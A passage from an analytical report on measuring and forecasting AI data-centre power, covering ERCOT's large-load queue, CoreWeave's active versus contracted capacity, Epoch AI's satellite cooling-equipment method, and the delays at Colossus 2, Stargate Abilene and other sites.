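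Developers also ask for room to expand. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 137 new requests, just received as of March 2026, totalling about 140 GW by 2036. The average request was for about 1 GW, roughly as much power as the largest running AI data centre known to Epoch AI, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1,037 MW of IT power. Many of these requests are probably options on future growth rather than plans to build. Counting them at full size assumes that every developer will use all the power it requested.

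Several companies can fairly count the same campus as part of their own capacity. At Abilene, Crusoe is the developer, Oracle is the cloud company and OpenAI is the lab that uses the site. Adding all three companies' claims to the campus would turn 824 MW of IT power into almost 2.5 GW. The error is harder to spot when the companies use different names for the campus or quote only a national total.

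Target dates also get lost when reports repeat each other's figures. ERCOT's 445.8 GW covers requests through 2033, and AEP Texas's 41 GW runs through 2030. Comparing either figure with the power live today makes the missing capacity look late, though most of it isn't due yet. A tracker should store the target year beside every announced figure and compare the figure with live power only when that year arrives.

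### What the latest disclosures show

CoreWeave, a neocloud, publishes active and contracted power separately each quarter. The newest figures, from Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026), are over 1.7 GW active and over 4.6 GW contracted in the third quarter of 2026. The contracted figure includes the active power, so about 2.9 GW is not yet active. The earlier rows in the table below come from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*.

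| Quarter | Active (GW) | Contracted (GW) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 0.59 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 41% |
| Q3 2026 | over 1.7 | over 4.6 | about 37% |

CoreWeave's active share of contracted power fell in the latest quarter even though the company switched on about 200 MW, because it signed contracts for more than 900 MW. The share can therefore fall when a company signs deals faster, even if construction hasn't slowed. Tracking active and contracted power separately is safer.

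CoreWeave's quarter also shows that capital spending is a poor proxy for live power over short periods. The company spent $14.5 billion, above its guidance of $11.5–13.5 billion, partly because it brought deliveries forward. It raised its spending outlook for the year but kept its forecast of over 1.85 GW of active power at the end of December. More than 1.3 GW of the contracted total is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain, and Global Data Center Hub notes that CoreWeave did not disclose in its release how much of this is live.

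ERCOT's queue separates the stages in more detail. These are the April 2026 figures that Data Center Frontier reports:

| Status | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72.0% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21.0% |
| Planning requirements met | 22.0 | 4.9% |
| Approved to energise but not operational | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energised | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | |

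ERCOT's label "No studies submitted" is slightly misleading because the category also includes power that the operator reviewed and did not approve, until someone finds another way to connect it. This category and the requests still under review make up the 93% of the queue that has no approved study.

The 5.9 GW covers cryptocurrency mines and other large electricity users as well as AI data centres, because ERCOT counts them all as large loads. ERCOT measures operational load by adding together the highest draw it has ever recorded at each site. On that measure, 65% of the 9.1 GW with approval to energise is operational.

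A monthly measure gives a lower share. The March update reports that approved sites with 9,042 MW reached a combined peak of 3,883 MW in one month, or 43%. ERCOT had to serve them at most 3,801 MW at any one moment. The update came out in March 2026 but labels the month March 2025, so the consumption figure may be a year older than the approvals, which would make 43% too low.

Most projects in ERCOT's queue have had little time to build anything, so the 1.3% is not a success rate. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that the queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW by November 2025. By August 2026 it had reached about 474 GW. The same 5.9 GW would be 9% of the late-2024 queue, though this comparison is rough because some of the live sites connected before then.

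The available evidence for PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, is about cost. Interconnection.fyi reports that PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion in auction charges, or 38%, to data centres. PJM's capacity auctions pay power plants to be available in a future year, and the amount they buy depends on forecast demand. The 38% can therefore reflect data centres that PJM expects as well as those already running, so it isn't comparable to the live share in Texas. If the forecast is too high, customers may end up paying for capacity that nobody needs.

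### The case for using announcements

Counting only energised power is the right way to measure current computing capacity, but it works badly for forecasting because it leaves out the power that companies are about to switch on.

In autumn 2025, CoreWeave had 0.59 GW of active power and 2.9 GW contracted. A year later, it had 1.7 GW active. A forecast of no growth would have been too low by a factor of 2.9, and a forecast that all the contracted power would be active within the year would have been too high by a factor of 1.7. Contracted power was the better predictor, though still a poor one. This result may not hold for announcements in general, because it comes from one fast-growing company in a year of strong demand, and signed contracts are much firmer than press releases.

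Announcements can also affect what happens next, because suppliers can plan around a site once a company publicly commits to it. Firmer commitments soon involve money. AEP Texas, for example, requires proof of financial capability and upfront funding for construction. Equipment with an 18-month lead time must be on order by now, in December 2026, for a site to open in June 2028. An announcement followed by equipment orders therefore provides information about 2028 that a count of live megawatts cannot.

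The sensible approach is to discount each megawatt according to its stage. Because the stages overlap, a forecaster first has to split the total into separate pieces. The invented campus has 400 MW energised, 800 MW contracted but not energised, and 800 MW only announced. Suppose the chances that these pieces will be live in a year are 100%, 50% and 10%. The expected live power is then:

(400 × 1.0) + (800 × 0.5) + (800 × 0.1) = 880 MW

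The 50% is close to CoreWeave's experience. The company added about 1.1 GW of active power in a year, equal to 48% of the 2.3 GW it had contracted but not yet activated at the start. The 10% is only an illustration. Forecasters need records of past delays and cancellations to estimate these chances properly, and the estimates will depend on how many months ahead they are forecasting.

Historical success rates are less reliable when the queue is changing quickly. If requests become easier to file, or more speculative developers join, the success rate of older projects will overstate that of new ones. Earlier in 2026, ERCOT considered applying a historical "realization rate" to its load forecast, but instead recommended that planners rely on projects that qualify for Batch Zero, a one-off study of all eligible large loads together.

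Batch Zero works as a filter. ERCOT said in August that developers had sent it 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules. It did not plan to advance the 21 that concerned the requirement to have a qualifying connection study. On 3 September, it told utilities which projects had conditionally qualified, according to Baker Botts (2026), a law firm that advises developers. Epoch AI also filters projects, including planned data centres only if construction has started and they have a significant chance of completion. This removes most speculative projects but limits most of Epoch AI's future coverage to the next two or three years.

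Later stages give better short-term forecasts. A large load in Texas must go through one of ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments before it can switch on, so the list of loads awaiting assessment gives some months' notice of new connections. ERCOT expected to assess six loads totalling 1,959 MW for connection in the first quarter of 2027 and up to 17 totalling 6,874 MW for the second. Together they come to as much as 8.8 GW, nearly as much as all the large load that had approval to energise in April. Some will miss their dates, and those that connect may take years to reach full demand.

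The discounts for different projects are correlated, however, because one government order can delay many sites at once. Abbott's order held up every large data centre waiting for approval in Texas. Delays may therefore not average out, even across a hundred nearly finished sites. Forecasts built from many sites need a wider range than the sites' separate risks would suggest, especially when most of the sites depend on one grid operator.

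## How can outsiders measure the power of a data centre?

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and most large AI sites remove that heat with outdoor cooling equipment. Outsiders can therefore estimate a site's power by identifying and counting this equipment in satellite images, without relying on the owner's announcements or a grid operator's queue. Epoch AI has published a method for doing this and checks the results against permits, chip counts and company statements.

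### Finding the site

Epoch AI first hears of most sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. These often name only a city or county, so its researchers search the area in satellite images. For example, they learned from The New York Times about Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. In images of the county, they found buildings on a large patch of newly cleared land and recognised them because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio.

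From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. To tell them apart, researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation close by. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to an FAS guide to reading overhead images.

Satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The amount of cooling gives a clue, because AI chips use so much power in a small space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a campus in Inner Mongolia, treats two of the campus's three zones as AI sites because they have enough cooling, and leaves out the third.

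Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, which is sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. According to FAS, a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so trackers look closely at each site only occasionally. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, for instance, uses five high-resolution images taken over more than two years of construction.

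### From fans to megawatts

To turn a count of machines into power, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the site's power:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
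- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A data centre's cooling capacity has to be somewhat larger than its IT power (the cooling overhead) because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. It is still smaller than the facility power.

The default peak PUEs, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, are informed guesses. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025, and a survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, found an average of 1.44 at sites of 30 MW or more. The peak should be a little above the average, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Choosing 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the estimate of facility power by 17%, even if the IT power is right.

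One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which standard industry conversions turn into megawatts:

- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling-tower tons
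- 48,160 tons × 4.396 kW = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this agreement confirms only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so a peak PUE of 1.2 would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW for each building, so someone who counted the fans correctly and applied the formula would get more than twice the published figure. Google may have installed spare towers, or some of the cooling may serve ordinary servers.

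### Chips, permits and company statements

Anyone who knows the number of chips can run the earlier calculation from power to chips in reverse, with the same 1.14 for computing equipment outside the AI servers:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI trusts this formula more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose how many chips a building holds.

The wording of a chip count can mislead. The first building at Stargate Abilene has about 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and 103 MW of IT power. Dividing 103 MW by 50,000 and then by 1.14 gives about 1.8 kW of server power per chip. Strictly, a GB200 is a module containing two processors, but industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 processors. A reader who took the name literally would count 100,000 processors and estimate the building's IT power at 206 MW, twice the correct figure.

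Outsiders can also estimate a data centre's power from its permits. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, so fifty 3 MW generators would suggest a 150 MW site. This rule is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centres, which increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak power. Permit files can also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, although some local governments publish nothing online.

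Sites can also differ from their permits or original plans. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, according to FAS, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, images from May 2026 showed that builders had regraded part of the land for a new nine-building design, so any estimate based on the original plans for that part is now out of date.

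Outsiders can use substations to help estimate how much power can reach a site. The Memphis utility had said that one of the new substations at Colossus would supply 150 MW. FAS saw another substation of about the same size in an image and inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. This method is less reliable where neighbouring factories might share the substation.

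Outsiders can also use images to check companies' statements. Khazna, which is building a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the structures visible in the images were only nearing completion in August.

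Epoch AI had six sources for facility power at Abilene, including direct reports and the results of its own models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. If the highest figure were right, that estimate would be 23% too low. Across the eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

Oracle later told investors, on 10 September 2026, that six buildings, with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer. That is exactly 103 MW each, the figure Epoch AI uses for IT power. Crusoe, the developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, so the match mainly shows that two partners in the project agree, and it isn't an independent test of the cooling model. The 103 MW figure does support the choice of 147 MW, since 147 divided by 103 gives a peak PUE of 1.43, which is reasonable for a site that cools with air.

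Other published figures for the same buildings are harder to interpret. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, from SynMax, a company that sells monitoring of energy sites, gives 120 MW for each of the first two buildings, a figure between the IT power and the facility power. Reports of capacity at the Stargate sites have generally been inconsistent, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

### How large are the errors?

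Epoch AI compared the cooling model's predictions with reference values from other evidence, such as chip counts, and found that the predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same reference values to tune it, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning. Based on product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

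A more cautious estimate is that 80% of the IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 MW. The range can be wider while little is known about a site. FAS reports that the calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

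Totals should be more accurate than estimates for single sites, because some estimates will be too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel. If the errors at the 99 sites were independent, an error of a factor of 1.4 at each would usually leave the estimate of their combined IT power within about 5% of the true value. But the errors are not fully independent, because many of the estimates use the same cooling model and assumptions about overheads. A mistake in either would push many estimates in the same direction, and adding more sites wouldn't remove it.

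Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Fairwater, its researchers mistook the cooling equipment for towers that evaporate water, and the model gave 1.5 GW. They recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. Evaporation removes a lot of heat, so a fan on a cooling tower corresponds to far more megawatts than a similar fan that only blows air. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW of facility power with the default PUE, so the first result was more than three times too high. The current estimate combines the images with company disclosures, filings and information about chips, and no longer relies on the cooling model.

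The cooling model doesn't cover standard Amazon Web Services buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Outsiders have to estimate these buildings' power from permits, chip numbers or company statements. This gap matters because Amazon spends more on capex than any other hyperscaler. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

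Floor area is easier to measure than cooling. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied 403 facilities that operated between May 2024 and April 2025, and used floor area to predict power capacity where they had no reported figure. These facilities average about 1,600 watts of facility power per square metre. At that density, the 100,000 square metres announced for Ajman would have a capacity of 160 MW, but the announced capacity is 100 MW. The method would more likely underestimate the capacity of a modern AI building because, as Guidi and colleagues acknowledge, newer AI facilities can be much denser than earlier cloud facilities. Floor area is still useful as a check, and the size of the Fairwater building revealed the 1.5 GW mistake.

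None of these methods measures the electricity a site actually uses. Guidi and colleagues had to assume that average draw was between 48% and 70% of capacity, which gave annual consumption of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours for the same 403 facilities.

### Which data centres do the trackers count?

Epoch AI's public database has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered its first 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 16 September 2026 it covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44%. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total comes from uncertain estimates of chip sales.

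A forecaster would multiply the tracked sites' compute by about 2.2 to estimate the world total. The multiplier would be 1.3 or 3.3 at the ends of the interval, so uncertainty about coverage affects the total much more than the error at any one site. A forecaster can measure growth using each site's dated history. Comparing the database's total from November 2025 with today's would count existing data centres that the researchers have since added to the database as new construction.

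The database leans towards large data centres because Epoch AI gives them priority and they attract more news coverage. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Its sites average 206 MW of facility power, compared with 40 MW for the facilities in Guidi and colleagues. (Part of the difference may be that a campus counted as one site in the first list can appear as several facilities in the second.)

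Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are easier to find, and five states account for 37 of the 99. Epoch AI applies a lower size threshold abroad to make the coverage more even. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so most older cloud buildings with AI chips are missing. Virginia has 7 sites in the database and 142 hyperscale facilities in the study by Guidi and colleagues, though many of the 142 presumably do little AI work.

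SemiAnalysis covers far more facilities, with over 6,000 at the latest count. It uses software to read satellite images, and compares the total power it finds across its sites with the power that shipped chips would need. If the chips would need more than the sites have, that suggests the list is missing sites.

| | Coverage | What it estimates | Main evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 99 AI sites | IT and facility power, chips | Cooling equipment, chip counts, permits, company statements | Free |
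| SemiAnalysis | Over 6,000 facilities | IT power, chips, tenants | Property records, permits, utility data, images | Paid |
| Guidi and colleagues | 403 US facilities | Facility power, electricity use | Reported capacity, floor area, images | Free |
| FAS | Two case studies | Construction progress, rough capacity | Images, company and utility statements | Free |

Trackers can also disagree because they draw the boundaries of a site differently. Epoch AI groups buildings with a common owner or operator if they are less than about 10 km apart, while SemiAnalysis also ranks clusters of several campuses linked by fast networks, so readers have to match the buildings before comparing the two. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the two largest clusters in the SemiAnalysis ranking in January 2026 were Google's, around Columbus, Ohio, and around Omaha, including Council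 Bluffs, Iowa. The Columbus cluster had over 1 GW, of which only about half was for AI. Amazon's New Carlisle site was the first to reach 1 GW on Epoch AI's timeline but came fourth in the SemiAnalysis ranking.

### Is the power live, and who uses it?

Cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can do, so missing equipment is strong evidence that the capacity isn't available. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, applied this reasoning to a New Jersey campus built for the neocloud Nebius. The developer had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. An image from 15 December showed that the second batch of chillers was still being installed, and the SemiAnalysis analysts concluded that only about 25 MW was live.

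A building can look finished long before anyone uses it, so a finished appearance is weak evidence that a data centre is operating. Fairwater's first building looked complete on 28 January 2026, but Microsoft said it became operational on 16 April. Someone who relied on the January image would have counted its 369 MW eleven weeks too early.

When no company says when a building began operating, Epoch AI often estimates the date from the pace of construction. In Omaha, it assumed that the first building was operational six months after its roof was complete. At Abilene, the latest image is from July 2026, and Oracle has confirmed only six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were operational by 1 November, because a similar building had taken about seven months from the same stage of construction. A quarter of the campus's current 824 MW is therefore extrapolated. Globaia's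 *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, marks when someone last checked a site, so that readers can see which parts of the line are inferred.

Some satellite images show signs of activity. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for coloured streaks on the cooling fans. These appear because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, and a spinning blade moves in between. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from towers at one building, while another had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI counted the second building as operational after later images showed moving fans and parked cars. These signs are especially useful in China, where fewer documents are available, but they show only that some cooling is running, and a half-empty building might look the same.

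Heat is more direct evidence of power use. Thermal images from a SynMax drone showed warm heat exchangers all along the first two buildings at Abilene, which is good evidence that both were drawing substantial power. The temperature of a heat exchanger can't show what the computers are doing or which chips they contain, although SynMax calls the images definitive evidence of live AI workloads on Nvidia chips.

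Even with thermal images, the start date remains uncertain. SynMax cites a report that both buildings came online on 31 July 2025, almost five months before Epoch AI counts the second as fully operational. The two sources may define the start differently, since a building can have some servers running for months before it is full.

Thermal satellites could make such checks routine. HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, can resolve details of about 3.5 metres, which FAS expects to be fine enough to show useful signs of heat from buildings and equipment. Analysts would need repeated images to catch interruptions. Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Ordinary satellite photographs of the finished buildings would not have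 shown these outages.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whose argument FAS discusses, wrote in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract. They now look too pessimistic about power, at least for capacity at sites with visible cooling, but their point about chips still holds because the chips are out of sight. Images taken during construction can sometimes show where rows of server racks will go, but Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

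Images don't reveal the tenant either. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative" and lists OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of Fairwater. SemiAnalysis's paid estimates even divide OpenAI's and Anthropic's power in each building between training and serving models. Anyone adding up OpenAI's computing power has to decide how much of Fairwater's 369 MW to include, and the public evidence is consistent with almost any share.

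## How much announced power arrives, and how late?

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the months in 2026 when five American sites would probably reach 1 GW of facility power. All five were already under construction, so their progress should have been easier to predict than that of a typical announced project. On the latest estimates, none reached 1 GW in its forecast month, and two still haven't reached it.

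The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's current database. Facility power here is IT power times a peak PUE of 1.2, except at Abilene, where it is 147 MW per building.

| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | Facility power in that month (GW) | Latest facility power (GW) | Reached 1 GW | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | 0.75 | 1.24 | By 23 March 2026 | 2 months |
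| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2026 | 0.29 | 1.50 | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026 | 0.39 | 0.76 | No, and no further growth projected | No date |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | 0.44 | 0.81 | No; July 2027 on the current schedule | 14 months |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | 0.59 | 1.18 | About 1 November 2026 | 4 months |

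Some of these dates are estimates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the site had 910 MW of IT power from 23 March, based on how long earlier buildings took. Amazon cools the buildings directly with air, so the peak PUE may be lower than 1.2. If it is below 1.1, the site reached 1 GW only when two more buildings opened around 19 October, nine months late. At Abilene, Oracle has confirmed only six of the eight buildings, or 0.88 GW.

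The Fayetteville forecast seems to have been wrong about the size of the site as well as the date. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which covers the same campus, the last two buildings opened in mid-June and brought it to 636 MW of IT power. Even a peak PUE of 1.4 would give only 890 MW. (Epoch AI had marked this forecast as borderline. Two more buildings are going up at the campus, but it is unclear whether Microsoft will use them.)

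At Prometheus, part of the shortfall may come from a recount. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says that in April 2026 the researchers removed five data centres and a tent from the site's total after an industry expert told them they were wrong about what these buildings held. The latest figure may still be too high. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* uses infrared drone video to put IT power at 471 MW at the end of August, and projects 676 MW for 30 November. The current database already gives 676 MW, so it appears to count the projected step as complete. With a peak PUE of 1.4, Prometheus would reach 1 GW in January 2027, eight months late.

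Counting gigawatts is more informative than counting sites. When Epoch AI made the forecasts, the five sites had a total of about 1.4 GW live and needed another 3.6 GW for each to reach 1 GW. Only about 30% of that 3.6 GW was live by each site's forecast month, and about 80% was live four months later, not counting any power above 1 GW at a single site.

### Colossus 2: the claims and the chips

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called it the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in its headline, presumably meaning that it would become the first. About a week earlier, a satellite image had shown 121 chillers at the site, enough to cool about 200 MW, and none of the chips were running yet.

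Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines satellite images with a filing from SpaceX's share offering. According to the filing, the first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as the power of the servers alone. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power.

| Date | Processors | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 |
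| 13 January 2026 | 110,000 | 239 |
| 6 April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 440,000 | 946 |
| Late November 2026 | About 580,000 (inferred from H100e) | 1,246 |

In January 2026, Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, and the advertised number of chips was 550,000. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* contrasted this with an Epoch AI estimate that the site had only 350 MW of cooling, enough for 160,000 chips at about 2.2 kW of IT power each. Epoch AI now thinks that only the first 110,000 were running, a fifth of the advertised number. The 350 MW of cooling is consistent with the 239 MW of IT power for those chips, because cooling is usually installed before the chips it will serve.

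Colossus 2 reached 550,000 processors between mid-June and late November, at least five months after Musk's claim. Epoch AI's revised forecast was more accurate. In January it moved its forecast for 1 GW from February to May, and the site reached 1 GW between early April and mid-June. Epoch AI also correctly forecast in November 2025 that the site would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026. The latest figure is 1.475 million.

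SpaceX reportedly claimed a combined 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 on 31 March 2026. Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus 1 at 340 MW. Adding 490 MW for Colossus 2 makes 830 MW, which is almost exactly 1.0 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The claim is therefore reasonable if SpaceX meant facility power and the second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running. Epoch AI dates that cluster from an image taken on 6 April, six days later. If only the first cluster was running, the two sites had about 0.7 GW.

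SpaceX's plans for 2027 are much larger. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that SpaceX has raised its estimate for the year from 10 GW to about 13 GW, with 3.6 GW under construction in early November 2026. They think 13 GW is possible and have identified more than 9 GW of it. Colossus 2, which started with an existing building, took fifteen and a half months to go from land clearing to 946 MW. At that pace, a site started in November 2026 would reach 946 MW in February 2028, so SpaceX would have to build much of the 9.4 GW not yet under construction faster than it built Colossus 2. It could still open the first part of each site in 2027, since the first 239 MW at Colossus 2 took less than eight months.

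### How much of Stargate is live?

Stargate is a $500 billion data-centre programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In September 2025 the partners had about 7 GW planned and aimed to have 10 GW committed by the end of the year, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). By April 2026, Epoch AI had observed work under way at seven American sites with just over 9 GW of planned facility power.

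Abilene was the only live site in April. Epoch AI reported its power as 0.6 GW on 17 April. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, so Epoch AI halved its estimate to about 0.3 GW of facility power, or about 3% of the programme, and moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. The live share is now about 13% if all eight Abilene buildings are running, or 9% if only the six that Oracle has confirmed are. Both current figures assume that no other American site has started since April. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still showed no live power at the second Texas site, where the first building was due in late 2026.

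Most of the missing power isn't late yet, because five of the other six sites aren't due until the end of 2028. Abilene took 29 months to go from land clearing to an estimated 1.18 GW. The last column of the table shows when each site would finish if it added power at Abilene's average rate.

| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Construction began | Due | Finish at Abilene's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
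| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | 2029 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | 2030 |

The two largest sites would miss their dates, although more buildings can go up at once on a bigger campus. Abilene also sped up, and about three quarters of its power arrived after mid-May 2026. The seventh site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory and will probably have no more than 0.3 GW.

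Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, argues that Stargate sites are taking longer and costing more than those of OpenAI's competitors. Delays at these sites don't necessarily leave OpenAI equally short of compute, because it rented most of its capacity elsewhere at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's total capacity at that time as 1.9 GW, which is probably IT power. The Stargate site in Abilene had 206 MW, about 11% of the total.

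### How common are delays and cancellations?

To measure a delay rate, a researcher has to choose a list of projects in advance and check the same projects later. News stories make a poor sample because a cancelled project gets more attention than one that opens on schedule. Estimates of how much capacity is delayed or cancelled differ widely. SemiAnalysis, for example, titled a 2026 article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

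A second small test uses a list Epoch AI published in June 2026, which gave dates for future computing capacity at each site. The current database shows the status of six large increases due between June and November.

| Site and expected compute (H100e) | Date expected in June | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, 740,000 | 14 June | Estimated to have arrived on that date |
| New Carlisle, 820,000 | 21 June | Estimated for 19 October |
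| Colossus 2, 1.1 million | 1 July | Arrived by 15 June |
| Prometheus, 1.0 million | 1 October | At most 770,000; about 1 million due in July 2027 |
| Abilene, 1.0 million | 1 November | Estimated to have arrived on that date |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, 990,000 | 15 November | Below 770,000, since it isn't in the top five |

Three of the six arrived on time or early, though the Atlanta and Abilene dates rest on Epoch AI's judgement of construction progress. This is a better record than the November 2025 forecasts had, but a June forecast had less time to go wrong, and most of the buildings already had roofs. The sample is tiny. It also includes only the largest sites from a list that leaves out speculative projects, so the delay rate for all announced data centres is almost certainly higher.

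Cancellations are harder to count because one company can drop a project that another then takes over. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe, the developer, on 900 MW of adjacent capacity. A list of OpenAI's plans would therefore show a cancellation even though the total planned around the site hardly changed.

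A project can also get bigger as its completion date slips. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open its first phase in March 2026 and finish in September 2027. The first building opened in April, but Microsoft has since changed the design, and Epoch AI now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected 2,064 MW for the end of 2029. Comparing only the completion dates would show a delay but miss the additional 432 MW.

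Epoch AI warns that some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power, and others when its first computing cluster is online. New Carlisle was "fully operational" in October 2025, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), but only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. Those seven had about 0.48 GW of facility power, 22% of the 2.2 GW planned.

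Delays also show up in company accounts. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion and blamed late "third party capacity deliveries", as Platformonomics recorded. The cut roughly equals its third-quarter shortfall, so Microsoft evidently doesn't expect to catch up by the end of December. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $5 billion would pay for about 130 MW, including chips. If only the buildings were late, it could represent around 400 MW. The cut is under 3% of Microsoft's capex for the year, and the company described the capacity as delayed rather than cancelled.

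### What holds the sites up?

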